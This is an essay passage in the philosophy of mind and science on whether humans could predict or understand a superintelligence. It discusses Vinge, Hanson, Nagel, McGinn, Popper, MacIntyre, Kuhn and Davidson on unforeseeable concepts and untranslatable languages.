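The event-horizon argument is therefore a good reason to expect that we won't foresee a superintelligence's particular plans. The unpredictability claim is stronger, because it means we can't even assign probabilities to what a superintelligence will do. To support it, one would have to show that we can't know a superintelligence's goals or the limits it works under. Not knowing its goals is a real problem, but we have the same problem with a stranger of average intelligence.

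### The goldfish and Mark Twain

People often understand things they could not have predicted. Few people can say offhand which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8,051, but once someone suggests 83 and 97, most can check the answer in a minute. Perhaps we could likewise understand a superintelligence's plans if it explained them afterward.

Vinge thought a less intelligent mind could not predict or understand a more intelligent one. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, More quotes a comparison Vinge liked to use. If someone brought Mark Twain forward to 1997 in a time machine, they could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, and Vinge thought Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge held that past technical progress had put people in Twain's position and that the singularity would put them in the goldfish's. He still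 thought so in 2008, when he told Orban (also in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*) that a goldfish could not understand their interview and that he held the event horizon view more strongly than most people.

Hanson replied to the goldfish analogy in his comment for the 1998 symposium. He denied that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each one incomprehensible to those far below it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything. Humans have general language and already know a fair amount about how minds can differ. Hanson granted that the best account of future minds may need concepts nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that no one could explain them to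 us. He also noted that groups of people understand things that no single member does.

This is a strong reply to the goldfish comparison, but a weaker one to comparisons with other animals. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes a message in which Vinge compares the likely gap in intelligence to that between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". Some chimpanzees have learned to sort symbols into general categories such as "food" and "tool". If abstract thought comes in degrees, humans might have some capacity for it but not enough to predict or understand a more intelligent mind.

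Insects probably understand nothing in our sense, so Hal Finney, a programmer, asked whether an insect's built-in model of the world works when that world includes humans. It mostly does. A butterfly avoids large animals, and it is right to avoid humans too, since some try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have thrived among humans without knowing what a house is. Finney concluded that we might predict some of what posthumans do, described in our own terms, even though their thoughts would remain far beyond us. He did not mention that natural selection fitted the butterfly's reactions to dangers its ancestors had met many times, so nothing in them prepares it for a new pesticide.

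### Whether humans can understand anything that can be understood

Damien Sullivan, who wrote to the same mailing list, thought there was no kind of mind fundamentally above ours. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that, with the right instructions and unlimited tape, can carry out any calculation that any other such machine can. A patient person with pencil and paper can do whatever Turing's machine does, so if a superintelligence is a computer program, a person could in principle run it. As Sullivan writes in *Re: The Singularity*, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". In his symposium comment he compared the gap between us and a superintelligence to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. He thought a difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch. He concluded that an open-minded person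 could understand anything a superintelligence could do, "given time and data".

The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), but he argued from explanation rather than calculation. He holds that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained, and that a more powerful mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, which people can add to with computers.

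The problem with Sullivan's version is that a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. Someone who spent 70,000 years working through Deep Blue's program would learn the move but not why it is good. John Searle made a related point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Defenders of machine intelligence reply that the system of man and rulebook understands Chinese even if the man does not. This reply doesn't help Sullivan, because he needs the person to understand.

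Deutsch's version avoids this objection, since an explanation that nobody understands explains nothing to anyone. But it is less secure, because nobody has proved that humans can explain everything that can be explained, whereas mathematicians have proved that Turing's machine is universal among machines of its kind. The main evidence for Deutsch's version is that science has gone well so far, but a species that had not yet reached its limit would have the same evidence.

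Memory and time matter more than Deutsch's "only" suggests. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can each be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, are all the same color. They also proved that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility takes up 200 terabytes. Someone reading twenty characters a second, without sleep, would need about 300,000 years to read it. A short proof may exist, but we can't count on that in general. In any formal system strong enough for arithmetic, no computable formula sets a limit on how long the shortest proof of a theorem can be, given the length of the theorem. If there were one, a machine could find out whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to the limit, and Alonzo Church and Turing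 showed that no machine can determine this for every statement.

Deutsch could answer that people will extend their own memory and speed until they can easily read the 200-terabyte proof. Vinge would probably have agreed, since he wrote in 1998 that "augmented participants might take it in stride". But the incomprehensibility claim is about humans as they are now, and someone who could read that proof in an afternoon would no longer be one of them, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

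### The case for permanent limits

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel offered a better comparison than the goldfish while arguing against Donald Davidson's doubts about wholly untranslatable ways of thinking. He noted that some people have a permanent mental age of nine and will never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, they might believe that nothing existed beyond what they could conceive, and they would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason to rule out that we are in the same position relative to some higher kind of mind.

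His nine-year-olds have general language, so Hanson's reply to the goldfish example does not apply to them. They can also follow a list of instructions with pencil and paper, which makes them as universal as anyone else in Turing's sense. Language and universal computation therefore do not supply whatever the children lack.

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and humans can grasp things that monkeys cannot. McGinn thought that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness, but that human minds are closed to this property. He argued that introspection shows us consciousness but not the brain, and that perception shows us the brain only as an object in space. An arrangement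 of objects in space does not seem able to explain consciousness. He also denied that we could infer the property, because the concepts we introduce to explain what we perceive are of the same general kind as those we started with.

The last step is the most doubtful. Owen Flanagan objected in *Consciousness Reconsidered* (1992) that scientists regularly introduce concepts of things they can't observe to explain what they can observe. Nobody has seen an electromagnetic field, for example, and the concept is little like any that physicists had before. McGinn can answer that a field is still spatial, but he needs a reason to think that future concepts must also be of spatial things.

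Daniel Dennett made a broader objection in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He pointed out that a monkey that can't understand electrons isn't puzzled by them either, whereas we can state the problems that are supposed to be closed to us. This difference is real, but being able to state a problem doesn't guarantee an answer we could follow. The question about red and blue numbers, for example, is one a bright ten-year-old could have asked.

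Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry (2017) distinguish being unable to represent something from being unable to find it intuitive. Nobody can picture curved four-dimensional space-time, but physicists can write down its equations and use them to correct the clocks on satellites. Vlerick and Boudry argue that the limits McGinn describes may be only limits on intuition, which people can get around with mathematics, instruments and one another's help. If so, a human might have a correct theory of a posthuman mind and still feel that it made no sense.

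None of these replies shows that humans could understand everything, but neither McGinn nor Nagel shows that a superintelligence would be entirely incomprehensible. Nagel's nine-year-olds understand a lot of the adult world. They know that planes carry people and that shops charge money, and an adult who tries can often explain the rest to them more simply. It is plausible that humans couldn't understand some of a superintelligence's reasoning, especially where no shorter explanation exists, but much less plausible that they couldn't understand anything it did or built.

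### The missing step

Our concepts could apply to a superintelligence even if we could follow none of its reasoning, because people can correctly apply a concept to something without following how it thinks or works. A nine-year-old is right to call a jet a plane without knowing how it flies. The concept of a whole number applies throughout the 200-terabyte proof, just as it does in Wiles's. Even if McGinn is right that an essential fact about consciousness is forever beyond us, we can still correctly say that a person with toothache is in pain. He argues that we lack one concept, which doesn't stop our others from applying. AI-written proofs and the games of the chess program AlphaZero also raise the question of whether a machine has some concept that people lack.

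However, some concepts depend on what is going on in a mind. In poker, a large bet on a bad hand is a bluff if the player wants the others to think the hand is good, and a blunder if the player has misread the cards. Someone who couldn't follow the player's thinking couldn't tell which it was. "Lie", "joke" and "promise" work similarly, while "bridge" and "flood" do not. If posthuman minds were incomprehensible, we might have little use for words like "lie" when describing them, which would be a partial conceptual failure. But, as with Hutter's outsiders, the concepts would lose only their usefulness, since a machine would still have either lied or not even if we couldn't find out.

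An argument that existing concepts would apply to nothing after a singularity would have to be about what existed then, not about our ability to understand it. Yudkowsky gave such an argument in 1998, when he answered the question "What will life be like after the Singularity?" with "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects the question. He thought that our default assumptions rest on evolution, on physics at the human scale and on game theory among mortals, and that none of these would survive. Game theory, for instance, needs more than one agent, and he doubted that there would be more than one, that their goals would conflict, or that resources would be limited. If a single mind absorbed all the others, "rival" and "bargain" would no longer apply to anything. But a thousand superintelligences competing for the same sunlight would be rivals, however little we understood of what they said to one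 another.

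## Whether concepts that do not yet exist can be foreseen

The event-horizon argument depends on machines becoming smarter than people, but another argument for unpredictability requires only that knowledge keep growing. If people in 2100 think with concepts that don't exist yet, nobody today can fully describe their world.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made this argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history from its laws or trends. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps, which run roughly as follows:

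1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it aims at a theory of that kind.

McDonough illustrates the step from the premises to the third line with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Publishing a theory can even help make its predictions false. As McDonough points out, capitalists could read Marx and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted.

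Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Popper found it convincing in itself because, as he wrote in his preface, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow" (quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*). He admitted that this was not a proof, but he published one in *The Open Universe* (1982), where he argued that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, if a computer due to finish a calculation at six o'clock could predict the answer at noon, it would already have the answer at noon, so the answer would no longer be a future result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

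Popper's proof is only about predicting one's own future results. A teacher can often predict what her pupils will work out next week because she worked it out years ago, and a superintelligence might predict the next decade of human science in the same way. But the proof also covers machines, so the superintelligence could not predict its own future results. If Popper is right, this limit applies to every growing body of knowledge, however intelligent those who hold it are.

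Philosophers still disagree about how much such proofs establish. Izolda Takács accepts that no physical agent can predict itself and thinks this refutes scientific determinism, the view that science could in principle predict everything. Syrakos, in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, discusses a related puzzle in which someone hears a prediction of what they will do and then does the opposite. He argues that the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict something while also acting to make the prediction false. This answers the puzzle well but does not settle Popper's case, since the computer in his example isn't acting to make a prediction false.

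Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, nobody has any of it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any such knowledge. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The article is right about the logic, but it also grants that large unforeseen discoveries are likely. A forecaster has the same problem whether the premise is true by logic or just very likely to be true.

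The step from the second line to the third is weaker than it looks, because knowledge does not influence everything. Popper acknowledged this, claiming to rule out predictions of history only so far as new knowledge might affect it. He allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will follow if a government cuts a tax. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system, unlike any society, is isolated and repetitive. Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which, like the feeding of Russell's chicken, last only as long as the conditions behind them. This distinction counts against the Accelerating Change school's curves of progress, but not against forecasts that rest on the laws of physics.

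### MacIntyre's wheel

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre put the argument in terms of concepts. He imagined a Stone Age forecaster predicting that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and in doing so invents the wheel, so nobody can invent it in the next ten years. Ballor's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's conclusion that "the prediction of radical conceptual innovation is itself conceptually incoherent".

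MacIntyre listed this as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* also mentions people's inability to predict some of their own future actions, and social life's resemblance to a game in which each player tries to guess what the others will do. Neither of these requires a new concept, just as poker players can surprise each other with the same 52 cards.

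In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre argued from unpredictability that attempts to explain social life scientifically are bound to fail. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of this but thought the argument did not need unpredictability. On his view, many human events are hard to predict because the way people interpret themselves partly makes the events what they are. For example, a crowd in a square is holding an election only if its members think of what they are doing as something like voting. If Taylor is right, new concepts can make some events possible, as well as help people describe them.

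The wheel example works because the forecaster has to give the wheel's design. If she said only that someone would find a way to move heavy stones with less dragging, she would be making a useful prediction without inventing anything. MacIntyre could answer that this is not a prediction of the wheel, since sledges on ice would also fulfil it. That is true, but a chief might need no more than this to decide whether to settle near the quarry.

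Gilbert and Berger (1975), in *On an argument for the impossibility of prediction in the social sciences*, made the most damaging objection to arguments of this type. These arguments rest on two premises, that important social developments depend on "original acts", such as having a new idea, and that nobody can predict an original act in detail. Gilbert and Berger argued that on one reading, original acts are in principle predictable in the relevant way. A special definition of "original act" makes such acts unpredictable, but then social developments do not depend on them. Gilbert and Berger also argued, against Popper, that a person or a scientific community could predict its own original acts.

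MacIntyre's use of "radical" has the same problem. If a concept is radically new only when nobody can describe it in advance by its purpose or effects, his argument holds but may apply to few inventions. If the wheel counts as radically new, people can foresee a good deal about radical inventions.

### Descriptions that come later

The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out in 1962 that some true descriptions of an event are unavailable when it happens. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows about everything as it occurs and immediately writes it down. In 1618 the Chronicler can record that Protestant nobles in Prague have thrown some officials out of a window, but cannot write "the Thirty Years War begins", because nobody can know yet that the war will last thirty years. The Chronicler also cannot record Isaac Newton's birth as the birth of a famous scientist.

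*What did Danto show?* separates two reasons why a description may come late. First, the outcome may still be unsettled. When the Thirty Years' War began in 1618, its length was unsettled, but people in Prague had the concepts "thirty", "year" and "war", and a pessimist among them could have guessed the right answer. Second, the facts may be settled but the concept missing. Many old astronomical photographs include images of black holes, taken before anybody knew how to recognize one. In 1831, Charles Darwin spent hours in a Welsh valley looking for fossils among scored rocks and perched boulders. Neither he nor his companion noticed the signs of a glacier, though he later wrote that a burnt-down house did not show what had happened to it more plainly than that valley did.

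Danto discussed only unsettled outcomes. Missing concepts matter more here because they limit how we can describe the present as well as the future. People in 2100 may describe something happening now with a concept we lack, and gathering more facts about it would not necessarily give us that concept.

### What a forecaster can still say

A forecaster can sometimes estimate how likely something new is without knowing what it will be. I. J. Good, who later described the intelligence explosion, published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a naturalist nets 200 butterflies in a wood, and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The estimated chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she has not yet caught is

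12/200 = 6%

She doesn't need a list of the missing species. Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction* makes a stronger claim than Popper's. It argues that nobody can list all possible innovations in advance, and that without such a list there seems to be no basis for meaningful probabilities. It gives the example of the swim bladder, which fish use to control their buoyancy and which evolved from primitive lungs. No list of the uses of lungs would have included it. The article is right that nobody could have given the swim bladder a probability beforehand, but Good's method can still estimate the probability of "something new". The method assumes that the next butterfly comes from the same wood. An intelligence explosion might be more like moving to another continent, in which case the 6% would be a poor guide.

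People can also foresee what a new idea will do. *The Perils of Prediction* includes a forecast from 1932 that people would grow animal parts, such as a chicken breast, without raising the whole animal. It matches a passage in Winston Churchill's essay *Fifty Years Hence*. Churchill called it absurd to grow a whole chicken to eat the breast or wing, and expected people to grow the parts separately in a suitable medium. He thought better knowledge of hormones would make this possible.

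Biologists had already kept tissue from a chick's heart alive in a dish, so Churchill was extending something he could have read about. But he could not have said which cells to use or how to make them multiply. Nobody in 1932 had the concept of a satellite cell, a kind of stem cell that repairs muscle, which Alexander Mauro first described in 1961. Mark Post's team grew a hamburger from a cow's satellite cells in 2013, and in 2020 a restaurant in Singapore began to sell chicken grown from cells. Churchill was right about the purpose, but his date was nearly forty years too early. He could also have worked out that somebody would have to make and pay for the medium that feeds the cells, because meat can't contain more energy than its cells take in. The cost of the medium became one of the industry's main problems.

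One success proves little, since people remember forecasts that came true. The same list includes Thomas Edison's 1910 prediction that within 15 years electric vehicles would use more electricity than lighting, and a 1966 forecast of moon bases by 1980. Edison had every concept he needed, and electric cars were a familiar sight in 1910, but he was wrong about what people would buy.

Some evidence suggests that new ideas often come when the problem and the materials are ready. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) lists inventions that several people made independently, including decimal fractions, logarithms and the electric telegraph, which Kelly credits to five inventors. A forecaster could have predicted such an invention without predicting who would make it. But the list leaves out ideas that only one person had, so we can't use it to estimate how common independent invention is.

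People can also forecast a purpose only if they can already state the problem. Kelly's blog The Technium suggests that people expect an invention when it has a good analogy to a familiar activity or fantasy. The World Wide Web fulfilled an old wish for a universal library, while virtual reality had no good analogy. But nobody in 1850 could have asked for antivirus software, because the problem it solves depends on computers, programs and networks. After several rounds of invention, many problems will be impossible to state without new concepts, and Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments are strongest for these cases.

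Even then, a forecaster can make a prediction in more general terms. Someone in 1850 could have predicted that people would go on inventing ways to damage one another's property, and that owners would pay for protection. *What did Danto show?* quotes the philosopher Louis Mink, who wrote that "every event may be predictable under some description" but not under others. In his example, we may predict from a famine that people will migrate, but not how many, when or where.

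### What faster discovery adds

Suppose that new concepts important enough to upset a certain kind of plan arrive at random, on average once every 50 years. If *r* is the number arriving per year and *T* is the length of the plan in years, the chance that the plan meets none of them is

P = e^(−rT)

For a ten-year plan this is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. If discovery becomes ten times faster, it falls to e^(−2), or about 14%. The numbers are invented, but by the same formula a one-year plan in the faster world has the same 82% chance as a ten-year plan in the slower one. So the growth of knowledge limits forecasts in the same way as before, only over a shorter time.

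That could still be very disruptive. A company can plan for one year instead of ten, but a twenty-year-old saving for a pension has to plan decades ahead. People would also have to learn in one lifetime as much as earlier societies learned over many generations. Those who couldn't keep up would live among things they don't understand. That problem concerns learning and the limits of human minds, neither of which Popper's argument covers.

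### Adding concepts and losing them

Our own concepts may still apply in 2100 even if the argument from the growth of knowledge succeeds completely and people then have thousands of concepts that nobody could have foreseen. When Malthus's forecast failed, "population", "food" and "starvation" still applied, and we need them to say that it failed. Similarly, the Chronicler's entry for a day in 1618 stayed true after historians learned to call that day the start of the Thirty Years War.

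*What did Danto show?* makes a similar point about the old photographs. The concept of a black hole did not affect an astronomer's claims about other parts of a photograph. If she had called the black hole's image an ordinary star, she was wrong, but "star" still applied to the other stars in the photograph.

New concepts can force people to qualify old rules. Before the sixteenth century, a mathematician could say that no number multiplied by itself gives −1. Then Rafael Bombelli worked out how to calculate with square roots of negative numbers, and that rule now holds only for real numbers, though two plus three is still five. Other concepts fall out of use because people find something better. Few sailors with satellite navigation work out their position from speed, heading and time, but the method still works when the receiver breaks.

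The philosopher David Roden suggests that posthumans may have diachronically emergent properties, meaning ones that nobody could work out before they appeared. Such properties might call for new concepts, but they would not remove the old ones. Scientists abandoned the concept of phlogiston because they found that nothing fitted it, and they have split other concepts that they found covered several different things. A doctor in 2100 may describe a patient in terms that nobody alive today could follow, and the patient may still have a broken leg, though the concept "leg" would stop applying if there were no legs.

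## Whether a wholly untranslatable way of thinking is possible

People who gain new concepts usually keep most of their old ones and can use them to discuss what has changed. A total break would require posthumans whose thought had nothing in common with ours, so that no sentence of theirs meant the same as any sentence of ours. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that nobody can make sense of a difference that large. He was replying to writers who thought that different peoples or periods have different conceptual schemes, meaning whole systems of concepts for describing the world. These writers included Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, philosophers of science who claimed in 1962 that a scientific revolution can leave the two sides without a common language.

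### Theories with no common measure

Kuhn and Feyerabend called such theories "incommensurable", a word from geometry. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole number of times. Mathematicians can still compare them, since the diagonal is √2 (about 1.41) times as long as the side. Kuhn likewise insisted that scientists can compare incommensurable theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*.

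Kuhn came to the idea as a graduate student in the 1940s, when he was reading Aristotle's physics and kept finding passages that looked like nonsense. They made sense once he stopped taking "motion" to mean only a change of place, because Aristotle's word also covered growth, decay and other kinds of change. In his 1962 book, Kuhn wrote that scientists in rival traditions disagree about which problems to solve, use the same words with different meanings, and even work in different worlds. One of his examples is the word "planet". In Ptolemy's astronomy the sun was a planet and the earth was not, and Copernicus reversed this. The sentence "planets orbit the sun" therefore makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary, since the sun would have to orbit itself.

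Two decades later, in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) explained that he and Feyerabend had both meant that when the meanings of terms such as "force" or "element" change with a theory, some of one theory's terms cannot be defined in the vocabulary of the other. By then he thought that most of the terms two theories share keep their meanings, and that translation fails only for a small group of terms that people learn together. For example, a student learns "force" along with "mass" by applying Newton's laws to real cases.

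Kuhn later explained these failures with a "no-overlap principle". Within one vocabulary, two kinds of thing can't share members unless one kind includes the other. An animal can be both a dog and a mammal, but not both a dog and a cat. Ptolemy's planets and Copernicus's planets break this rule, because Mars is in both groups while the sun and the earth are each in only one. Kuhn concluded that a historian can't add Ptolemy's term to modern astronomy and has to become bilingual, learning the old vocabulary and keeping it separate from the new.

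Philosophers disagree about how much Kuhn changed his mind. He said he had only ever meant "some difference in some meanings of some words". Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, replies that this was far from obvious in the 1962 book, while McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis was local from the start. On either reading, the later version of Kuhn's thesis supports only the claim that some concepts would fail.

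Feyerabend's version is stronger. He thought that when a new theory replaces an old one, all of the old theory's terms change meaning, including those scientists use to report what they observe, and that the new theory can imply that the old concepts apply to nothing. That is conceptual failure in this report's sense, but it normally affects only one theory's vocabulary, so a physicist who decides that nothing has mass as Newton understood it can still buy potatoes by the kilo.

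### Davidson's argument

Davidson begins by identifying a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. German and English speakers can therefore share a scheme, and two groups have different schemes only if translation between them fails. He thinks nobody can check whether two schemes differ by setting their own aside and comparing them from outside, because a person who lost all language would also lose the power of thought.

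Davidson first considers total failure, in which no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other. A quick objection is that any evidence that we couldn't translate a creature's noises at all would be equally good evidence that the noises weren't speech. Davidson thought this was true but didn't want to make it true by definition, so he looked for reasons. One is that we can't ascribe speech without ascribing beliefs. If we take an alien's noise to mean "the bridge will flood by noon", we credit the alien with a very specific belief, or with pretending to have one. We can hardly do that unless we can match some of its noises to our words, and if we can't match any, the alien might be singing rather than speaking.

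Anyone who still believes in wholly alien conceptual schemes needs a way to recognize one without translating it. Davidson found two suggestions in the literature, that a scheme *organizes* reality or experience and that it *fits* them.

Organizing a closet means arranging the things in it. In the same way, a language can organize the world only by sorting the things in it, and to say that another language sorts them differently, we have to be able to pick out the same things. If an alien word covers both frogs and newts, for example, we can report this only because we and the aliens both distinguish animals from ponds. The same is true if a language is said to organize experience instead of the world. Experience consists of events such as stubbing a toe or feeling warm, and a language that sorted those would be a lot like ours.

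The suggestion that a conceptual scheme fits the evidence concerns whole sentences. In Davidson's view, a theory that fits all possible evidence, past, present and future, is simply a true theory, and saying that it "fits the facts" adds nothing to calling it true. An alien scheme would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable". We could use this as a test only if we understood truth independently of translation.

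Davidson argues that we have none, and relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski held that a satisfactory theory of truth for a language must imply, for every sentence *s* of that language, a statement of the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*

where *p* translates *s* into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. With an untranslatable sentence, an English speaker has nothing to write after "if and only if". Davidson took Tarski's test to capture our best intuition about how people use the concept of truth, and so he thought we had no grip on the idea of a true sentence that we couldn't translate.

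This is the most doubtful step. English speakers can use Tarski's test to check a theory of truth that they have written in English. They couldn't write such a theory for a language that had no English translation, but its own speakers might write one in a suitable extension of their language, and that theory could pass the same test. Similarly, a sentence about enzymes can be true even though a tenth-century monk could not have completed the statement of its truth conditions.

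### Different concepts or different beliefs

In cases of partial failure, some sentences translate and others don't. Davidson gives the example of a friend who sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Both are two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Either the friend has misjudged the mast's position, or he uses the word "yawl" for what others call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using the word differently.

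An interpreter who starts from nothing faces this problem with every sentence. She can observe which sentences a speaker accepts, but that depends both on what he means by them and on what he believes, and she knows neither. Davidson thinks she has to begin by assuming that he is right about most things (the "principle of charity"), because otherwise she has no translation and so no way to find any mistakes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) adds that she looks for something in their surroundings that causes both the speaker's words and her own response, and takes the words to be about that.

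Davidson infers that no evidence can force us to say that people have different concepts rather than different beliefs. Suppose posthumans hear about the tenant with two running copies and say "only one person owes the rent". They may have a different concept of a person, or they may share our concept and think that one of the copies doesn't count. If Davidson is right, whether our concept of a person has survived is partly up to the translator.

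That seems right for a single word. It is less convincing if "person", "promise", "age" and "death" all shift together, as Kuhn's groups of terms do. A translator could then introduce four new words or attribute dozens of strange beliefs to the posthumans, and introducing the words would be simpler. Davidson himself let interpreters use simplicity as a guide, though he would deny that it draws a sharp line between differences in concepts and differences in beliefs.

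Davidson also denied that everyone shares one conceptual scheme. He wrote that if we can't make sense of saying that schemes differ, we can't make sense of saying that they are the same either. So his argument doesn't imply that posthumans would think as we do.

### Understanding without translation

Sankey (1990), in *In defence of untranslatability*, and Kuhn, in his reply to Davidson, both point out that people can understand what they can't translate. Sankey observes that if understanding a language required translating it into one we already had, nobody could learn a first language. Bilingual people don't translate in their heads either, so they may understand a foreign expression that has no equivalent in their other language. Melogno (2020), in *Interpretación, traducción y comunicación, variedades de la inconmensurabilidad*, explains that Kuhn distinguishes a translator, who already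 knows two languages and looks for equivalents, from an interpreter, who knows one and has to learn the other. Melogno treats communication as a third process, independent of both. For example, a tourist and a stallholder can agree on a price by holding up fingers, without learning or translating a word.

Davidson can accept much of this, because anyone who learns an alien language from scratch has shown that humans can interpret it. A harder question is whether a language might exist that no human could learn. Kirk Ludwig identifies a premise that would rule out such a language, which is that any speaker can in principle interpret any other speaker in any environment. Together with the principle of charity, this premise implies that no radically different conceptual schemes exist.

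The premise is a strong one. Posthumans might live inside a simulation and talk only about objects in it. They could interpret one another by attending to the same objects, but we would see only the computer running the simulation. We might learn their language if they let us in, and that may be all "in principle" requires. But the premise also covers "any environment", and in ours we would have almost no evidence of what they meant.

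### Minds that can translate us when we can't translate them

Translation may also work in only one direction. Davidson mentions in a parenthesis that he will neglect such asymmetries. Mark Walker, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, considers beings as far above us in intelligence as we are above apes, and thinks we should expect an asymmetry. Adults can translate everything a five-year-old says, but the child can't do the same for them. Similarly, superintelligent beings might be able to translate all our sentences into their language, while we could translate only some of theirs. Since Davidson wanted to show that the idea of a different scheme is incoherent, he needed to rule this case out too.

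Walker's example weakens Davidson's argument, but it also weakens the case for total conceptual failure. If superintelligent beings can say everything we can say, their language contains our concepts. They may find some of them useless, as we do "phlogiston", but they could still state in our terms which ones apply to their world. Similarly, an adult who knows far more about money than a five-year-old still agrees that coins are round.

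Walker also suggests that superintelligent beings might have moved beyond language. East African vervet monkeys make different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and other vervets respond by running up trees, looking at the sky or checking the grass. These calls carry information, but on Davidson's view they are not a language. Walker proposes that a "hyperlanguage" might relate to our languages as our languages relate to these calls. Davidson's argument is about languages, so it would not apply to a hyperlanguage.

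Nothing rules that out. But the vervets' calls also show how much can carry over between very different systems. We can say that a vervet's leopard call is accurate when a leopard is nearby, even though vervets have no word for accuracy. Users of a hyperlanguage could presumably say when our sentences were accurate, including some about them.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds and Williamson's Martians

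Nagel brought up people with a permanent mental age of nine because he took Davidson to be an idealist, someone who thinks reality can contain only what humans could conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, thinks this reply is incomplete. It explains why most people find it natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp, but it doesn't address the argument from Tarski, which was Davidson's reason for doubting that there are truths we couldn't state.

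Edward then shows that Davidson never had to be an idealist. He imagines a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The players tell her that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they try to show her how, but she can't follow, and tests suggest that she never will. She has every concept the explanation uses, including "king", "move" and "checkmate". Similarly, a superintelligence might state truths in good English that no human could understand. The 200-terabyte proof about red and blue numbers is close to a real example.

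So even if Davidson is right that every language is translatable, we might still be unable to understand the thoughts of posthumans. He was arguing about what a language can express, and a reader may know every word of a text and still be unable to follow it. For the same reason, if we couldn't follow a posthuman's reasoning, that would not show that it used any concept we lack.

Timothy Williamson described a harder case in 1987, which *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006) sets out and tries to answer. Cats can probably think some simple thoughts but can't think about complex numbers, and Williamson argued that creatures could evolve whose thoughts are as inaccessible to us as ours are to cats. In his example, superintelligent Martians who speak fluent English as well as Martian tell us that only their more "jejune" expressions have English equivalents. Williamson concluded that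 Davidson must choose between tying truth to human abilities and holding that anyone who speaks a language is potentially omniscient.

The Martians' English gives us the evidence Davidson asked for. We can translate part of what they say, check that they are sensible and honest in that part, and then take their word that the rest is speech too.

Mantykoski accepts that speakers are potentially omniscient and denies that this is absurd, since it means only that they could *in principle* learn everything. On this view, intelligence comes in degrees but rationality doesn't, and any creature that uses language is rational. Cats can't have thoughts because they have no language, so we can't draw conclusions about the step from humans to Martians from the step from cats to humans. The Martians could add their terms to English, as mathematicians did with "Hausdorff space", a space in which any two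 points have neighborhoods that don't overlap. It is an English term even though many English speakers will never grasp it.

Some humans do understand "Hausdorff space", which weakens this comparison. If the Martians added a term to English that no human could ever use, only the Martians could say more in English than before. If nobody with a human brain could learn a term in any amount of time, it is hard to see how we could learn it "in principle", unless we may also change the brain.

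Mantykoski's second reply is that if humans couldn't learn Martian even in principle, it would be a "superlanguage" rather than a language, and would express "supertruth" rather than truth. Davidson's thesis then holds, but only because of what "language" means. Someone who expects posthumans to be utterly alien could accept this and still predict that posthumans will use a superlanguage.

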